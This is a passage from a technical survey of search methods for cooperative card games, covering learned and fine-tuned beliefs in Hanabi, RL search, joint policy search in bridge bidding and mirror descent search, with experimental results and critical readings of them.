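One-move rollouts took only 6 seconds per game and kept an average of 55% of the gain from exact search. They kept less of it with better blueprints, from 63% with the weakest of the three to 41% with the strongest. A larger blueprint, trained for 72 hours, averaged 24.42 without search, and one-move rollouts raised that average only to 24.43.

That larger blueprint scored 24.62 with learned beliefs and 16-move rollouts, and 24.66 with exact beliefs and one searcher. The 24.66, from June 2021, is higher than the 24.62 that Fickinger and colleagues reported as a record three months later. Ataraxos's 24.654 matches the 24.66 within sampling noise, so this blueprint, with one searcher using exact beliefs, had already reached the present level of play in two-player Hanabi.

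Training the belief network also takes time away from training the blueprint. Hu and colleagues tried different splits of 24 hours between the two. More time for the blueprint always improved its score without search, but the score with search began to fall once the belief network had too little training time. The best split was about 18 hours for the blueprint and 6 for the belief network.

### When search leaves familiar positions

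The belief network learns from blueprint play, but search is useful because it finds moves the blueprint would not make. This mismatch causes two kinds of error.

If only Ann searches, the correct belief still follows from Ben's blueprint. But her unusual moves lead to histories that were rare or absent in training, and the network's estimates may be poor there. If Ben searches too, his moves no longer mean what they meant in the training games. In the earlier example with kinds A, B and C, Ben's discard ruled out kind A because the blueprint would have had him hint. If his search makes him discard whatever Ann holds, kind A should keep its probability of 1/2 after the discard. More training on blueprint games would only move the network's estimate closer to zero, which is the correct value when Ben follows the blueprint.

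Hu and colleagues tested this by letting both players search independently in the five-card game. The average score was 24.34, compared with 24.48 for one searcher and 24.08 for none, so the second searcher undid about a third of the first one's gain. The loss was much smaller than with SmartBot, where the score fell to about 14 points when two players searched independently. This may be partly because a network's probabilities are hardly ever exactly zero, so its belief doesn't become empty when a partner does something unexpected.

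The results for full rollouts point to the first kind of error. Full rollouts took more than twice as long as 16-move rollouts but scored 0.06 points lower with the 20-hour blueprint and 0.39 lower with the 1-hour blueprint. The researchers suspect that full rollouts more often lead the player into positions that were rare in training, where the beliefs are poor. A search that relies on the blueprint's value estimates may avoid these positions because the blueprint tends to undervalue them.

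In support of this, they report that the belief network failed completely at some point in 0.1% of games with full rollouts, compared with 0.0083% with shorter ones. These failures alone can't explain the lower scores, because even if every failed game had scored 0, the average would have fallen by at most 0.025 points. Noise is another possible cause, because final scores vary more than estimates made after 16 moves. The exact search in these tests always used full rollouts, so the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

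### Retraining the beliefs during play

*A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling* (Sokota, Hu and colleagues, 2022) updates the belief network during play. The method, belief fine-tuning, is meant especially for search by both players, which requires a public belief over both hands. This belief depends on the players' prescriptions, so a fixed network could account for new prescriptions only if it received them as input. The researchers knew of no successful attempt to do this on a large scale.

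Belief fine-tuning gets around the problem by training the network after the search has fixed the latest prescription but before using the network to interpret the resulting move. Each turn goes as follows:

1. The program samples many possible hidden situations from its current belief.
2. It simulates the next move in each one, using the prescription that the search has chosen.
3. It records what everyone would see in each case.
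4. Starting from the network's original weights, it trains the network to predict the hidden situation from what everyone sees.

In the sender-receiver game, suppose the network learned from a blueprint in which the sender sends the bit, but search has switched the sender to the opposite code. In the simulation, half the samples pair a bit of 0 with a message of 1, and half pair a bit of 1 with a message of 0. After training on these samples, the network predicts a bit of 0 when the message is 1. The network doesn't need the new code as an input because the training examples already follow it.

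The samples in step 1 come from an approximate belief, so an error on one turn can carry over to the next. Simulating complete games from the start would avoid this, but the program could keep only the games that matched the public record exactly, and after a few dozen moves hardly any would.

The first experiments measured the accuracy of the beliefs over 300 games using cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the true card. Lower is better. Fine-tuning took 10,000 training steps at every decision.

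| Who searches | Belief covers | Rules of the game only | Network | Network with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | both hands | 2.08 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| One player | that player's hand | 1.73 | 1.52 | 1.39 |
| Both players | both hands | 2.12 | 1.81 | 1.62 |

Fine-tuning helped most when both players searched. If the loss was measured with natural logarithms, its fall from 1.81 to 1.62 means the typical probability assigned to the true card rose from about 16% to 20%.

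Fine-tuning also helped when nobody searched, even though the players then behaved exactly as in training. Sokota and colleagues suggest that a network of limited size cannot represent every possible history well, and that fine-tuning lets it specialise in the positions that could come next. Their tests with smaller networks fit this explanation. A network with a quarter as many units had a cross-entropy of 1.87, but fine-tuning all of it lowered this to 1.69, about the same as the full-size network without fine-tuning.

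### What better beliefs did for the score

To test whether better beliefs improved play, the researchers combined them with Fickinger and colleagues' search method, which trains the policy itself during play. They tested five-card Hanabi with the usual eight hint tokens and with two. Each average comes from 2,000 games and has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.04.

| Hint tokens | Blueprint | One searcher, exact beliefs | Both search, exact beliefs | Both search, network alone | Both search, fine-tuned beliefs |
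|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24.23 | 24.59 | 24.62 | 24.35 | 24.58 |
| 2 | 22.99 | 23.61 | 23.76 | 23.35 | 23.69 |

When both players searched, fine-tuned beliefs kept about 90% of the gain from exact beliefs in both the ordinary eight-token game and the two-token version. The network alone kept 31% with eight tokens and 47% with two. But in the ordinary game, two searchers with fine-tuned beliefs did no better than one searcher with exact beliefs. In the two-token game, they may have done better, by 0.08 points.

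The program's forecasts help explain why the network alone did so poorly. At each turn, the researchers used rollouts from the public belief to estimate how much the search's policy would improve on the blueprint. With the original network, the program overestimated its improvement throughout the game and kept choosing changes that would have been good if its beliefs had been right. With fine-tuning, the forecasts were mostly close to those from exact beliefs, but they became somewhat too high towards the end.

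The seven-card game, where exact beliefs are out of reach, gives a less favourable picture of fine-tuning:

| Who searches | Network alone | Network with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One player | 24.14 | 24.18 |
| Both players | 23.71 | 24.18 |

The blueprint averaged 23.67. Fine-tuning made search by both players worthwhile, but two searchers scored no higher than one. The 0.04-point gain for one searcher narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). Learned Belief Search, the simpler program, had done at least as well, reaching 24.26 with one searcher, no fine-tuning and a blueprint with the same average. This doesn't show that fine-tuning harms the beliefs, because the two programs also search differently.

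Fine-tuning also takes a lot of compute. At the standard setting, a game with 60 decisions takes 600,000 training steps, while training Ataraxos's belief network for Hanabi took a million steps in total. Far fewer steps may be enough. In a test where nobody searched, 100 steps reduced the cross-entropy from 1.68 to 1.64, and both 1,000 and 10,000 steps reduced it to 1.61. The researchers didn't repeat this test with players who search, whose beliefs need more correction.

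Even so, the program has to fine-tune again for each new public belief. This is practical for a search that needs only the belief at the current position, but Sokota and colleagues warn that it may be too slow for methods like those used in poker, which evaluate many possible future beliefs within one search.

### Planners with learned beliefs in 2026

Recent planners use other methods to try to keep learned beliefs accurate, though many of the tests involve a single decision-maker. *Neural Bayesian Filtering* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2025) summarises a belief as a list of numbers, called an embedding. To update it, the program samples possible states from the embedding, simulates one step for each, weights the results by how well they fit the new observation, and compresses them into a new embedding. The simulation can use any policy, so the network needs no retraining when behaviour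 changes, provided the new beliefs resemble the kinds it learned to represent. The experiments cover tracking a chaotic system and a pursuit problem, but not choosing moves for a team.

Solinas, Haluška and colleagues built a planner on this method in *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026). The planner stores an embedding at every point in its search tree and trains the belief network on games it plays using the search. The training data therefore include the unusual positions that search produces, which were missing from the training data for Learned Belief Search.

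Solinas and colleagues tested the planner on six versions of three single-agent problems. It had the best average score in three of the six versions, including a medium-sized maze in a version of Pac-Man with a limited view, where it scored 78.1 and the best competitor scored 54.2. In another problem, the agent has to work out its position along a line. On the larger version of that problem, an older planner with simpler beliefs scored 14.4, against 13.0 for their planner. They suggest that the method could represent public beliefs in games by including the players' policies in the simulation, but they did not test this.

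*SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) plays the competitive card game Skyjo without computing probabilities for the hidden cards. During training, its network also has to predict who will win and how the players will rank, which encourages it to keep information relevant to those outcomes. The program won up to 75.3% of games against the same program without these predictions. Skyjo players have no teammates, so the result provides little evidence about interpreting a partner's signals.

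*Before We Act* (2026) applies learned beliefs to teams of robots that handle objects together. Each robot starts from its planned movement and considers a few alternatives, such as waiting, slowing down or retreating. It uses a belief learned from its own history to estimate how its teammates would respond to each one. The network learns its own categories for what may happen next, without labels for what the teammates intend. These categories have no fixed meaning, unlike the possible hands in a card game.

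The strongest team results come from Ataraxos. For Hanabi, Sokota and colleagues reused the network designs from Learned Belief Search and trained each belief network for one day on a single graphics processor. With two players, the average score was 24.454 without search, 24.614 when one player searched and 24.654 when both did. With five players, it rose with each added searcher, from 23.485 with none to 24.410 with all five.

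Adding a second searcher lowered the score in Learned Belief Search, although the belief networks had the same design. Ataraxos limits how far each search can move a player's policy from the one the belief network learned from. This principle comes from mirror descent search, which Sokota and colleagues developed because beliefs based on the blueprint become unreliable when search changes the players' behaviour too much.

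Ataraxos also plays dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two "peasants" cooperate against a "landlord" and cannot see each other's cards. When neither side searched, the peasants' average score was 0.707. It rose to 0.827 when only the peasants searched and fell to 0.612 when only the landlord did. Sokota and colleagues take the peasants' gain as a sign that search is especially useful for coordination. But the two changes are similar in size, and the averages with search have standard errors of about 0.035, so the experiment doesn't show that search helps the team more than it helps the lone player.

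## Fine-tuning the policy during play to find joint deviations

SPARTA and Learned Belief Search can't look for joint deviations, because they evaluate each action assuming that everyone follows the blueprint afterwards. RL search, which Fickinger and colleagues introduced in 2021, can in principle find them. It continues training the neural network by reinforcement learning during the game, but only on the next few moves from the current position.

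### What the program trains for

Let *h* be the number of moves that the program reconsiders, and let *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on be the rewards from now on. The program looks for the policy π̃ that earns the most if the players use it for *h* moves and then return to the blueprint π_b:

max over π̃ of E[ *r*₁ + … + *r*ₕ (playing π̃) + all later rewards (playing π_b) ]

Simulating the rest of every game would be slow, so the program uses the blueprint's own estimates for the later rewards. The blueprint is a network that gives *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected future score after action *a* in situation *s*. If *s*ₕ is the situation after *h* moves, the objective becomes

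max over π̃ of E[ *r*₁ + … + *r*ₕ + max over *a* of *Q*(*s*ₕ, *a*) ]

Each search goes as follows:

1. The program samples possible hidden cards from the current belief.
2. For each sample, it simulates *h* moves. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries a random one.
3. If the game isn't over by then, it adds the blueprint's estimate of the remaining score to the last reward.
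4. Starting from the blueprint's weights, it trains the network for several thousand steps. The examples are a mixture of these simulated moves and moves stored from the original training, which keep the process stable.
5. It simulates 10,000 games with the new policy and 10,000 with the blueprint. It uses the new policy only if the average is higher by a set margin.

If the new policy passes this check, it stays in use for the next *h* moves. Otherwise the program follows the blueprint for the current move and searches again on the next turn.

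The training in step 4 is Q-learning. Suppose action *a* in situation *s* earned a reward *r* and led to situation *s′*. The new estimate *Q̃*(*s*, *a*) should then equal *r* plus the value of the best next action, so training reduces the squared error

( *Q̃*(*s*, *a*) − [ *r* + max over *a′* of *Q′*(*s′*, *a′*) ] )²

Here *Q′* is a copy of the network that stays fixed for a while, so that the target doesn't shift with every adjustment. (The full formula also allows for a discount on later rewards.)

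A simplified example shows how this can find a joint deviation. Under the blueprint, Ann discards and the team averages 20 points. She could instead give an unusual hint. The blueprint has Ben respond by discarding, and the team then averages 19.5 points. If he played his newest card instead, it would average 21. SPARTA values the hint at 19.5 and rejects it. In RL search, some simulated games happen to include both the hint and the play, and from these the network learns that playing is worth 21 after the hint. When it next updates its estimate for the hint, the maximum in the formula is 21 instead of 19.5, so the hint is now rated above the discard.

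### Searching alone and searching together

In the single-agent form, Ann samples from her private belief and assumes Ben will follow the blueprint on all his turns. She can plan a sequence of her own moves, but she can't find the hint in the example because the simulated Ben never changes his reply.

The multi-agent form samples from the public belief and trains both players' policies together. It can't use Ann's private belief, because that depends on Ben's hand, which he can't see, so he couldn't reproduce the search. The trained network gives an action for every hand a player might be looking at, so it is in effect a prescription for each player. If it passes the check, everyone switches to it at once.

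This also makes Ann's next move easier to interpret. The players only have to run the new network on each hand she might have seen, whereas multi-agent SPARTA needs a separate search for each one.

A table would have to cover about 20²⁰ joint policies for just two moves. The network avoids this because each adjustment to its weights changes its estimates for many similar hands. If a hint works in simulated games where Ben's newest card is a red 1, the network can apply this to hands that differ only in the other cards. It can learn a new rule for millions of hands from a much smaller sample. However, it may generalise wrongly, and training is not guaranteed to find the best rule.

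### Results in Hanabi

Fickinger and colleagues tested both forms in two-player Hanabi, with the usual eight hint tokens and with two. The single-agent search looked three moves ahead, trained for 5,000 steps and required an improvement of 0.05 points. The multi-agent search looked two moves ahead (one for each player), trained for 10,000 steps and required 0.035 points. The table gives average scores, with the share of perfect games in brackets.

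| Program | Eight hint tokens | Two hint tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 24.23 (63.2%) | 22.99 (17.5%) |
| SPARTA, one searcher | 24.57 (73.9%) | 23.60 (25.9%) |
| RL search, one searcher | 24.59 (75.1%) | 23.61 (27.9%) |
| SPARTA, multi-agent | 24.61 (75.5%) | 23.67 (26.9%) |
| RL search, multi-agent | 24.62 (75.9%) | 23.76 (31.0%) |

In the ordinary game, RL search and SPARTA perform equally well, within sampling error. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the blueprint is already too strong there for more search to help much.

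In the two-token game, the two methods again score about the same when one player searches. With multi-agent search, RL search leads by 0.09 points, but this is about 1.8 times the standard error of the difference, so it could still be chance. The share of perfect games is stronger evidence, because RL search leads by 4.1 percentage points over 2,000 games per method, which is nearly three standard errors. RL search probably has an advantage in this harder game.

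The results fit the idea that joint deviations produce the advantage. Looking three moves ahead instead of one didn't measurably change the average score while the partner's policy stayed fixed, and the advantage appeared only when both players' policies could change. But the researchers didn't count the joint deviations the program found. Multi-agent SPARTA also skips some searches when a player has too many possible histories, while RL search has no such limit, so part of RL search's lead may come from searching more often.

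The check in step 5 is also fairly noisy. The experiment's standard errors imply that final scores have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so averages over two separate sets of 10,000 games would typically differ by about 0.025 points by chance alone. That is not far below the 0.035-point margin for multi-agent search. Using the same deals for both policies would reduce this noise.

### Time and hardware

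When only one player searched, RL search took 69 seconds per move to look one move ahead, using 20 processor cores and two graphics processors. SPARTA took 4 seconds with five processor cores, so it is the better choice for a one-move search.

RL search has a greater advantage when the search is deeper. Looking three moves ahead took 88 seconds, only 28% longer than looking one move ahead. Fickinger and colleagues estimate that each move in Hanabi can lead to around 500 new positions, counting the possible card draws. A search that treated every position separately would have to consider about 250,000 times as many positions to look two moves further ahead.

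The multi-agent form took 180 seconds per move, so a game with 60 moves would last three hours. These times are only a rough guide, as Sokota and colleagues later listed 35 seconds per move for single-agent RL search and 450 for multi-agent SPARTA in *The Update-Equivalence Framework*. They also report that the final check usually fails and that both methods depart from the blueprint on only a handful of turns per game. The program therefore discards most of the policies it trains during play.

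### One shared search

In the multi-agent experiments, Fickinger and colleagues simplified the engineering by running each search once and giving the result to both players. This passed no private information between them, because the search used only public information and each player could in principle have run it independently.

The shared search gave both players exactly the same new policy. To achieve this separately, they would need the same starting weights, random numbers and arithmetic throughout thousands of training steps. A small difference could lead them to adopt different conventions if two were about equally good, like the two opposite codes in the sender-receiver game. The Hanabi scores show what a team can gain from a shared search, but not whether separate players could reproduce it reliably.

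### Starting from a weak blueprint

Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may get stuck near a weak blueprint and miss a very different solution. This could happen even in the sender-receiver game if the blueprint has the sender always send 0 and the receiver always pass. In the simulated games, the sender occasionally sends a random message unrelated to the bit. The receiver therefore does worse by guessing than by passing, and learns to keep passing. The sender then has no reason to start sending the bit. Changing both policies at once makes it possible to find the better solution, but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

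*Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (Hu, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates a similar trap with ordinary training. In its game, Ann stands on a balcony and Ben stands next to a lever. Pulling it produces either a trampoline for Ann to land on or a tiger that eats Ben. Ann can see which it will be, while Ben sees only whether she jumps. If they both do nothing, they score 0. The best plan is for Ann to jump only when there is a trampoline and for Ben to pull the lever only when she jumps, which averages 0.1 points.

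One standard learning method found this plan in 2 of 20 runs, and another found it in none of 24. Early in training, Ann jumps at random, regardless of what the lever will do, so Ben presumably learns that pulling it is dangerous and then never gives her a reason to jump.

Fickinger and colleagues tested weak blueprints in the single-player Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, using a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the action probabilities directly, instead of Q-learning. Fine-tuning during play raised a partly trained policy's score from 1,880 to 5,510. Using the same number of additional samples for ordinary training raised it only to 1,920. Fine-tuning also raised the score of a randomly initialised network from 60 to 2,730.

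With the best blueprint, the program scored 8,080 using fewer samples per move, so the choice of blueprint still mattered. Monte Carlo tree search with the same blueprint scored only 5,820, even though it used 4,489 samples per move and fine-tuning used 621. This supports the claim that generalising between similar situations saves work outside team games too. It is unclear how much fine-tuning improved on the best blueprint itself, because one statement in the paper implies that this blueprint scored below 4,040 and another implies about 9,400. Ms. Pac-Man has no teammates, so these results provide no evidence about joint deviations.

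### Checking a short list of joint deviations

Hu, Sokota and colleagues found joint deviations without retraining a network. Their program, IMPROVISED, considers only a small set of these deviations. It looks for a move that would seem like a mistake under the blueprint, so that the partner notices something unusual and can work out the intended response.

Human Hanabi players call one such move a finesse. Suppose the red stack is empty, Ben has just drawn a red 1 and a third player, Cara, holds a red 2. Ann gives Cara a hint that normally means "play this card". Ben can see that Cara's card would fail if she played it now. If he trusts Ann, he can conclude that his new card is the red 1, so he plays it without a hint about it. Cara then successfully plays her red 2. A search that assumes Ben will follow the blueprint predicts that Cara's play will fail, so it rejects the hint.

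IMPROVISED handles this in three steps:

1. Using public information, Ann and Ben each list the hints to Cara that the blueprint would not give, and the cards that Ben could play in response.
2. For each pair, they average over the possible hands, counting the value of the pair or of the blueprint, whichever is higher. This is because Ann will use the pair only when it beats the blueprint. The averages determine how Ben will respond to each hint.
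3. Ann looks at the actual hands and gives the best of these hints if she expects it to beat the blueprint. Ben recognises that the hint is not a blueprint move and gives the agreed response.

There are at most ten hints Ann can give and five cards Ben can play, so the program compares no more than 50 pairs of hint and play. This is possible because Ben's response can depend only on public information and Ann's hint. As a result, the program can't find a joint deviation in which Ben also has to use what he alone can see.

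The blueprint in the tests was a network trained to predict moves from human games. The researchers chose 200 positions in which a finesse would work if Ann and Ben both did their part. The blueprint made no finesses and SPARTA made 15. IMPROVISED made 51 when it chose Ben's response by expected score, and 62 when it chose by the probability of an improvement.

In full three-player games, the version that used expected scores raised the average from 17.8 to 23.54 points. The researchers don't report SPARTA's scores in these games, so it is unclear how much of this gain required joint deviations.

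Whether a joint deviation by two players works can also depend on the conventions that the rest of the team still follows. When the researchers forced Ann and Ben to make a finesse, the network trained on human games played the right card as Cara, the third player, in 86% of cases, while three programs that had learned without human data did so in only 32% to 43%.

### Later uses of fine-tuning

In the belief fine-tuning experiments, the main later use of RL search in a team game, Sokota and colleagues retrained both the policy and the belief network during play. With seven cards per hand, each move took 310 seconds when both players searched and 100 seconds when only one did, and the average score was the same in both cases.

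Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) have since developed the approach further in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, retraining policies during play in two-player games with opposed interests. In Battleship, their program won over 80% of games against opponents that didn't search. In the large games they tested, training for many steps worked better than a method that makes only one update per decision.

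Kubicek and colleagues restored the original weights after each game. In early experiments without this reset, training for one position seemed to make play worse in others, because all positions share the same network. This sharing also lets training generalise across positions, which makes fine-tuning efficient. RL search limits the harm to other positions by starting every search from the blueprint's weights.

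*Test-time Multi-agent Coordination by Decomposed Value Gradient Flow* (2026) presents SCOUT, a method that adjusts the actions a trained team policy proposes and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It moves the actions in a few small steps towards higher estimated value. In one example, two players each choose a number between −2 and 2. The best pair is −1 and 1, which earns 4 points, while the reverse earns 2. SCOUT found a coordinated pair in five steps. A method trained to balance imitation against high scores produced numbers near zero instead. SCOUT's value estimates came from demonstrations by players who already coordinated, so the example doesn't show that it can invent a new convention.

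Ataraxos also searches during play without retraining its policy network. The search adjusts only the probabilities of the actions available at the current decision. Sokota and colleagues trained the network beforehand, for two days on one graphics processor.

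## Joint policy search and mirror descent search: improving a team without the public belief

Multi-agent SPARTA and multi-agent RL search rely on the public belief, so they have to work out what a player would do in every private situation they might be in. Joint policy search and mirror descent search improve a whole team's play without doing this. Researchers tested joint policy search in contract bridge bidding. Mirror descent search, developed in Hanabi, later became part of Ataraxos, the program that beat the best human player at the board game Stratego.

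### Where public-belief planning breaks down

A public-belief search divides its limited time among all the private situations that are still possible. If a program can run 10,000 rollouts per decision, it gets seven or eight for each of the 1,326 possible private hands in Texas hold'em, but only about one for every thousand possible hands at the start of a two-player Hanabi game. A program that searched only the private situation its player is actually in could use all 10,000 rollouts on it.

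Sokota and colleagues describe the extreme cases. If the only public fact is how many turns have passed, the search must consider every situation a player could be in on that turn. If nothing is public, as in the sender-receiver game with lost messages, the search must solve the whole game, so there is no reason to search during play.

Bridge is much closer to these extremes than Hanabi. Each player holds 13 of the 52 cards, so there are about 635 billion possible hands, roughly 65,000 times as many as in two-player Hanabi. Players also learn less from the rules alone. The literal content of a Hanabi hint rules out some cards, whereas the rules of bridge don't define what a bid reveals about the bidder's hand.

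### Splitting a joint change into local terms

In *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*, Tian, Gong and Jiang (2020) show how to search for a joint deviation without re-evaluating the whole game for each combination of changes. They prove that the change in the team's expected score is exactly a sum of local terms, which are zero wherever the policy stays the same.

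Let *h* be a complete state of the game, including the hidden cards and all past moves. Let *v*(*h*) be the team's expected score from *h* under the old policy, and *v*(*h*, *a*) the same after action *a*. If π′ is the new policy and P′(*h*) is the probability of reaching *h* under it, the local term is

ρ(*h*) = P′(*h*) · [ Σₐ π′(*a* | *h*) · *v*(*h*, *a*) − *v*(*h*) ]

The bracket is the gain from using the new policy for one move at *h* and the old one afterwards. The terms add up to the full change because we can switch the team to the new policy one move at a time, starting with the first. Each switch changes the expected score by the bracket, weighted by how often the new policy reaches *h*. The proof of SPARTA's guarantee adds searched moves one at a time in the same way.

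The sender-receiver game shows how this works when two players must change together. Suppose the sender always sends 0 and the receiver always passes, which scores 6 points. Sending a 1 lowers the score by 0.1 points. The program considers changing two decisions so that the sender sends a 1 when the bit is 1 and the receiver guesses 1 after receiving a 1.

| Decision that changes | Probability of reaching it | Gain there | Local term |
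|---|---|---|---|
| Sender, when the bit is 1 | 1/2 | 5.9 − 6 = −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Receiver, after a 1 (the bit is then 1) | 1/2 | 9.9 − 5.9 = 4 | 2 |

The terms add up to 1.95, so the team's average rises from 6 to 7.95. In a second round, the program can have the receiver guess 0 after a message of 0. This adds another 2 points and brings the average to 9.95, the best possible score.

The calculation must use the new policy's probabilities. Under the old policy the receiver never gets a 1, so the old probabilities would give the receiver's change no value and lead the search to reject the sender's. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard method for solving poker games, computes its local terms from the old policy. This lets it treat each decision separately, but the terms don't add up to the exact effect of a joint change.

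Joint policy search uses the formula as follows:

1. It goes through the game once and records the old policy's value and probability for every state.
2. It picks a decision and tries an action there, then does the same at a decision that could follow, down to a chosen depth.
3. For each combination, it recalculates the probabilities of reaching the affected states and adds up the local terms.
4. It adopts the combination with the highest total, or changes nothing if no total is positive.

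Step 4 guarantees that the team's expected score never falls. The work grows with the number of states plus the number of combinations. It would grow with their product if the search evaluated the whole game each time. Tian and colleagues measured speed-ups of 3 to 30 times.

### What joint changes add in small games

The first tests used small two-player games. In the communication game, a sender uses seven binary signals to report a secret number from 0 to 127, and the team scores 1 if the receiver names it. In the bidding games, players each see a private number and take turns making higher bids, so each bid gives the partner information but also raises the target. The researchers ran CFR from 1,000 starting points, then applied joint policy search to its solutions.

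| Game | CFR | CFR, then joint policy search | BAD | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication, seven signals | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Miniature Hanabi | 9.11 | 9.50 | 9.47 | 10 |
| Bidding, numbers 0 to 15 | 10.47 | 10.56 | 9.81 | 10.75 |
| Two-suit miniature bridge, numbers 0 to 5 | 2.60 | 2.74 | 1.31 | 2.89 |

Joint policy search improved the average score in every game but usually didn't reach the best known score. It changes only one decision at each depth, so it misses improvements that require changing several at the same depth, such as the meanings of two different signals. In most of the games, it also did worse when it started from random policies than when it started from CFR's solutions.

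A less exact version sometimes did better. In miniature Hanabi, Tian and colleagues reached the perfect score of 10 by adding up the terms for only one randomly chosen state per decision. The sampling errors presumably helped the program escape a solution where the exact version got stuck. But with sampling, a round can also make the policy worse, so they ran 100 rounds and reported the best result.

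The exact version avoids the public belief but still has to visit every state, about 2.1 million in the largest of these games. Bridge has too many states for this, so the researchers needed the sampled version.

### Learning to bid in bridge

Bridge is played by two pairs of partners. Before playing the cards, the four players hold an auction in which each bid must be higher than the last. The final bid, called the contract, names a trump suit (or none) and the number of tricks that the side that made it must take. Partners can't show each other their cards, so they describe their hands through bids, and human pairs agree on elaborate conventions for doing so. A bid of two hearts, for example, once meant a very strong hand but now usually means a weak one with many hearts.

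Tian and colleagues first trained a neural network to bid by playing against itself, then improved it with joint policy search. In a small share of the training games, the program stopped partway through the auction and tried combinations of calls by one player and that player's partner, while the opponent between them followed the current policy. It estimated the value of each combination from 25 rollouts and added the best one to the network's training examples. After training, the network could bid without searching.

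During training the program had access to all four hands. This creates a risk of strategy fusion, the error of letting players act on cards they can't see. To limit this risk, the program combined a call's value in the sampled deal with the network's estimate of its value over all the deals that would look the same to the bidder. This is an approximation, and bridge also has opponents, so the guarantee against lower scores no longer applies.

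Bridge researchers measure strength in International Match Points (IMPs). Two teams play each deal, or board, twice with the seats exchanged, and a scale converts the difference in their results into IMPs. Tian and colleagues regard 0.1 IMPs per board as a meaningful gain for a program, and put the gap between a top professional team and an advanced amateur one at about 1.5.

The next table compares ways of continuing the network's training. The opponents were ten other networks, which the researchers had trained separately without search.

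| Further training | Share of games with search | IMPs per board |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | – | 0.27 ± 0.13 |
| Search over one player's calls | 1% | 0.37 ± 0.11 |
| Joint policy search | 1% | 0.47 ± 0.11 |
| Joint policy search | 5% | 0.66 ± 0.11 |
| Joint policy search | 10% | 0.39 ± 0.11 |

The best result for joint policy search is far above the result for one player, but the two used different amounts of search. When both used search in 1% of games, the joint version led by 0.10 IMPs, which is about as large as the uncertainty. Increasing the share of games with search stopped helping at 10%, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. The experiment suggests that joint changes help in bridge, but the small games provide much clearer evidence.

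After 14 days of training, the program beat WBridge5, a bridge program that had won several computer championships, by 0.63 IMPs per board over 1,000 games, with a standard error of 0.22. The previous best margin was 0.41, but over only 64 games, so the two results are compatible with equal strength.

Tian and colleagues say their margin gives the program a 99.8% probability of winning a standard match, but that figure is the confidence that the program is better on average. If each of the 1,000 games was one board, the results had a standard deviation of about 7 IMPs per board, and the program would win a 64-board match about 77% of the time.

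The match tested only the bidding. A solver with access to all the cards calculated how many tricks each side could take, whereas WBridge5 bids for ordinary play, in which players can't see all the cards. WBridge5 also interprets bids by human conventions, so it may have misread bids that meant something different in the network's system. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

### Bridge programs since 2020

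Later programs have won by larger margins. *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024) reports beating WBridge5 by 1.24 IMPs per board over 1,000 games, compared with an earlier result of 0.85. This appears to be the largest published margin. The program's network first learned a standard human bidding system from examples and then improved through reinforcement learning. The result suggests that starting with a good convention can help more than using a better method to search for one.

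WBridge5 is still the usual opponent in 2026, although it was not the best bridge program even in 2019. That year, the ACBL, the North American bridge federation, reported that WBridge5 had lost its semifinal in the World Computer Bridge Championship to Micro Bridge by 182 to 140.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more recent test of search in bidding. Language models helped create both the bidding rules and a search that used them. Over five runs, the rules with search beat the rules alone in 60% of cases with the smallest search budget, 72.5% with eight times that budget, and 66.5% with sixteen times. In one run, the rules rewarded suit bids without limit, so the program kept bidding up to contracts it couldn't make. Adding search still won about four times in five against those rules alone, but the program lost more than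 5,000 points per board to WBridge5.

The best-known victory over bridge champions did not involve bidding. In 2022, NooK, a program from the French company NukkAI, outscored eight world champions in Paris. Imperial College London's *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* explains that the champions played 800 deals, each playing both their own cards and those of their "dummy" partner, so they had no teammate to inform. The champions and NooK both played against other computer programs rather than each other (Fortune, 2022). The result shows great skill at card play but is no evidence about communicating with a partner.

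### Search as one more step of training

Mirror descent search avoids the public belief by treating search as a continuation of training. A training algorithm repeatedly updates a policy, usually making many small changes at once. During play, a player needs the next update only for the current decision. Sokota and colleagues call a search and a training algorithm *update equivalent* if the search always chooses actions with the probabilities the algorithm would assign after one more update.

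Single-agent SPARTA, apart from its 0.05-point threshold, corresponds to an algorithm called policy iteration, which always switches to the action with the highest estimated value. This works well for a single decision-maker, but a team can lose points if everyone switches at once. Mirror descent makes a more cautious change. As in single-agent SPARTA, the player uses rollouts to estimate the value *q*(*a*) of each legal action *a*. The player then multiplies the blueprint's probability for each action by an exponential factor that grows with this estimate, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

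π_new(*a*) = π_b(*a*) · exp(*η* · *q*(*a*)) / Σ_c π_b(*c*) · exp(*η* · *q*(*c*))

The step size *η* controls how strongly the new probabilities favour actions with high estimates. If *η* is zero, the player follows the blueprint, and if it is very large, the player almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. The new probabilities maximise the estimated score minus a penalty for moving away from the blueprint, with the penalty weighted by 1/*η*.

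All players can search at once without having to repeat a partner's search. Each player needs only the blueprint and a private belief. These beliefs are slightly wrong because they assume teammates have followed the blueprint, but the errors should be small if search changes the teammates' behaviour only a little.

### Why small steps help

A game with one simultaneous move shows what can go wrong when everyone searches. Ann and Ben each either keep to the blueprint or change, without seeing what the other does:

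| | Ben keeps | Ben changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps** | 5 | 6 |
| **Ann changes** | 6 | 0 |

If Ann assumes that Ben will keep to the blueprint, changing looks one point better. Ben reasons the same way, so both change and the team gets 0. Now suppose that each changes only with probability *e*. The team's average score is

5(1 − *e*)² + 6 · 2*e*(1 − *e*) + 0 · *e*² = 5 + 2*e* − 7*e*²

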